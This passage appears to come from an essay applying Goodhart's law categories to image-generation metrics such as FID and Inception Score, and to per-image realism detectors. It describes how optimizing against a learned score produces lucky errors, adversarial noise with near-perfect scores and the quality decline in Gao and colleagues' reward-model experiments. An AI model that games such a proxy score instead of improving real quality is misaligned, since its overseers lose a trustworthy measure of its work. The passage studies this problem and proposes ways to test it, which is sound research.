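| Regressional | Choosing a high score also means choosing lucky errors | Publishing the luckiest of 25 training runs |
| Extremal | The score moves into a range where its usual link with quality breaks down | An IS of 660 for pictures with obvious artifacts |
| Causal | Someone changes the score without changing what normally causes it | Resampling portraits to match the real label shares |
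| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the score | Submitting altered noise with a near-perfect IS to a benchmark |

Resampling is an especially clear causal case. Among ordinary generators, better training tends to improve both the portraits and their label shares, so FID and quality improve together. But resampling the portraits to match the real images' label shares lowers FID without changing any portrait.

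Gao and colleagues use the same categories to interpret their curves. They attribute the shortfall in the early gain mainly to regressional errors and the later decline mainly to extremal ones. Simple regressional noise could not explain the decline, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that extremal failures can come suddenly. The decline in the language-model experiments was smooth enough to predict, but it may not be under stronger optimization or with other judges.

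Fréchet hacking fits none of the four variants of Goodhart's law well. The fixed noise pattern in *AdvFD* looks like an attack, but a generator that learned such a pattern in training would have no goals of its own. The noisy pictures are unusual, but their FID of 2.56 isn't extreme, since many ordinary generators score better. The closest match is causal Goodhart, which includes direct manipulation of the metric.

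Feature leakage from pretrained discriminators is also hard to classify, because it can distort FID even when nobody is optimizing FID or selecting by it. It most resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who trains general test-taking skills. Students improve on two tests, but their results on one become a worse predictor of their results on the other. Similarly, pretrained features can improve both the pictures and their FID while weakening the connection between picture quality and FID.

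The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that regressional errors are not really a case of Goodhart's law, because the measure is as good at high values as it was before. The luckiest training run supports this view, since FID is no less accurate for that generator than for the others. The post also calls the adversarial category too broad. Manheim replied that the paper had acknowledged this category was less clear than the others and needed more work.

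### Scores for sets and detectors for single images

FID cannot detect whether a particular picture is unusual. A single picture has no covariance, so if its features are $f(x)$, the formula becomes

$$\|f(x)-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

The lowest possible value goes to a picture whose features all equal the average for real photographs, and such a picture would be very strange. If the 2,048 features were independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical photograph would be about $\sqrt{2048}\approx 45$ units from that average. Even a set of 50,000 flawless, real photographs would have a poor FID if they all showed one breed of dog.

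IS cannot be used to grade a single picture either. In a set of one, the average label probabilities are the same as the picture's own, so the divergence between them is zero and the score is always 1. The nearest equivalent for one picture is the classifier's confidence, but that does not measure how typical the picture is. Noise altered to raise the confidence would score higher than an ordinary photograph of a cluttered room.

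A per-image realism detector examines one picture and estimates how likely it is to be a real photograph. Reward models are a closer comparison than FID because they also grade one output at a time, although they estimate preference instead of realism. Some of the findings should carry over to such a detector, while others would need a separate test:

| Finding | Would it apply to a per-image detector? |
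|---|---|
| Selecting the highest scores also selects lucky errors | Yes, if the detector makes errors |
| Following a network's gradient can give noise an excellent score | Probably, unless training made the detector resistant |
| Quality rises and then falls under strong optimization | Plausibly, but the position of the peak needs a test |
| Resampling by label improves the score | Not by matching label shares, because each picture keeps its own score |
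| Incidental objects such as seat belts affect the score | Needs a test, because the detector learned a different task |
| One noise pattern improves the score of a whole set | Needs a test, because the pattern would have to work picture by picture |
| Training on the score improves the pictures | Needs a test, especially for variety |

A generator trained only to pass a per-image detector could repeat one convincing picture, whereas a Fréchet distance would penalize the lack of variety. So the gains Yang and colleagues got by training on Fréchet distances don't show that training on a detector would work as well.

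A detector that flags unusual pictures, used to keep a generator's output familiar, might not prevent extremal failures. The detector would also be a learned judge that the generator could exploit, and it might reject real photographs of rare scenes. Staying close to familiar output also doesn't guarantee a better result. When Gao and colleagues penalized their language model for moving away from its original output, the effect on the gold score was much like stopping training early.

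Researchers could test a detector directly by optimizing a generator against it at several strengths and having people rate the pictures at each stage. An unoptimized generator would show how well the detector worked before the training, and a separate measure of variety would reveal whether the generator repeats itself. If the detector's score kept rising after the human ratings had levelled off or fallen, the researchers would know roughly how much optimization the detector could withstand.
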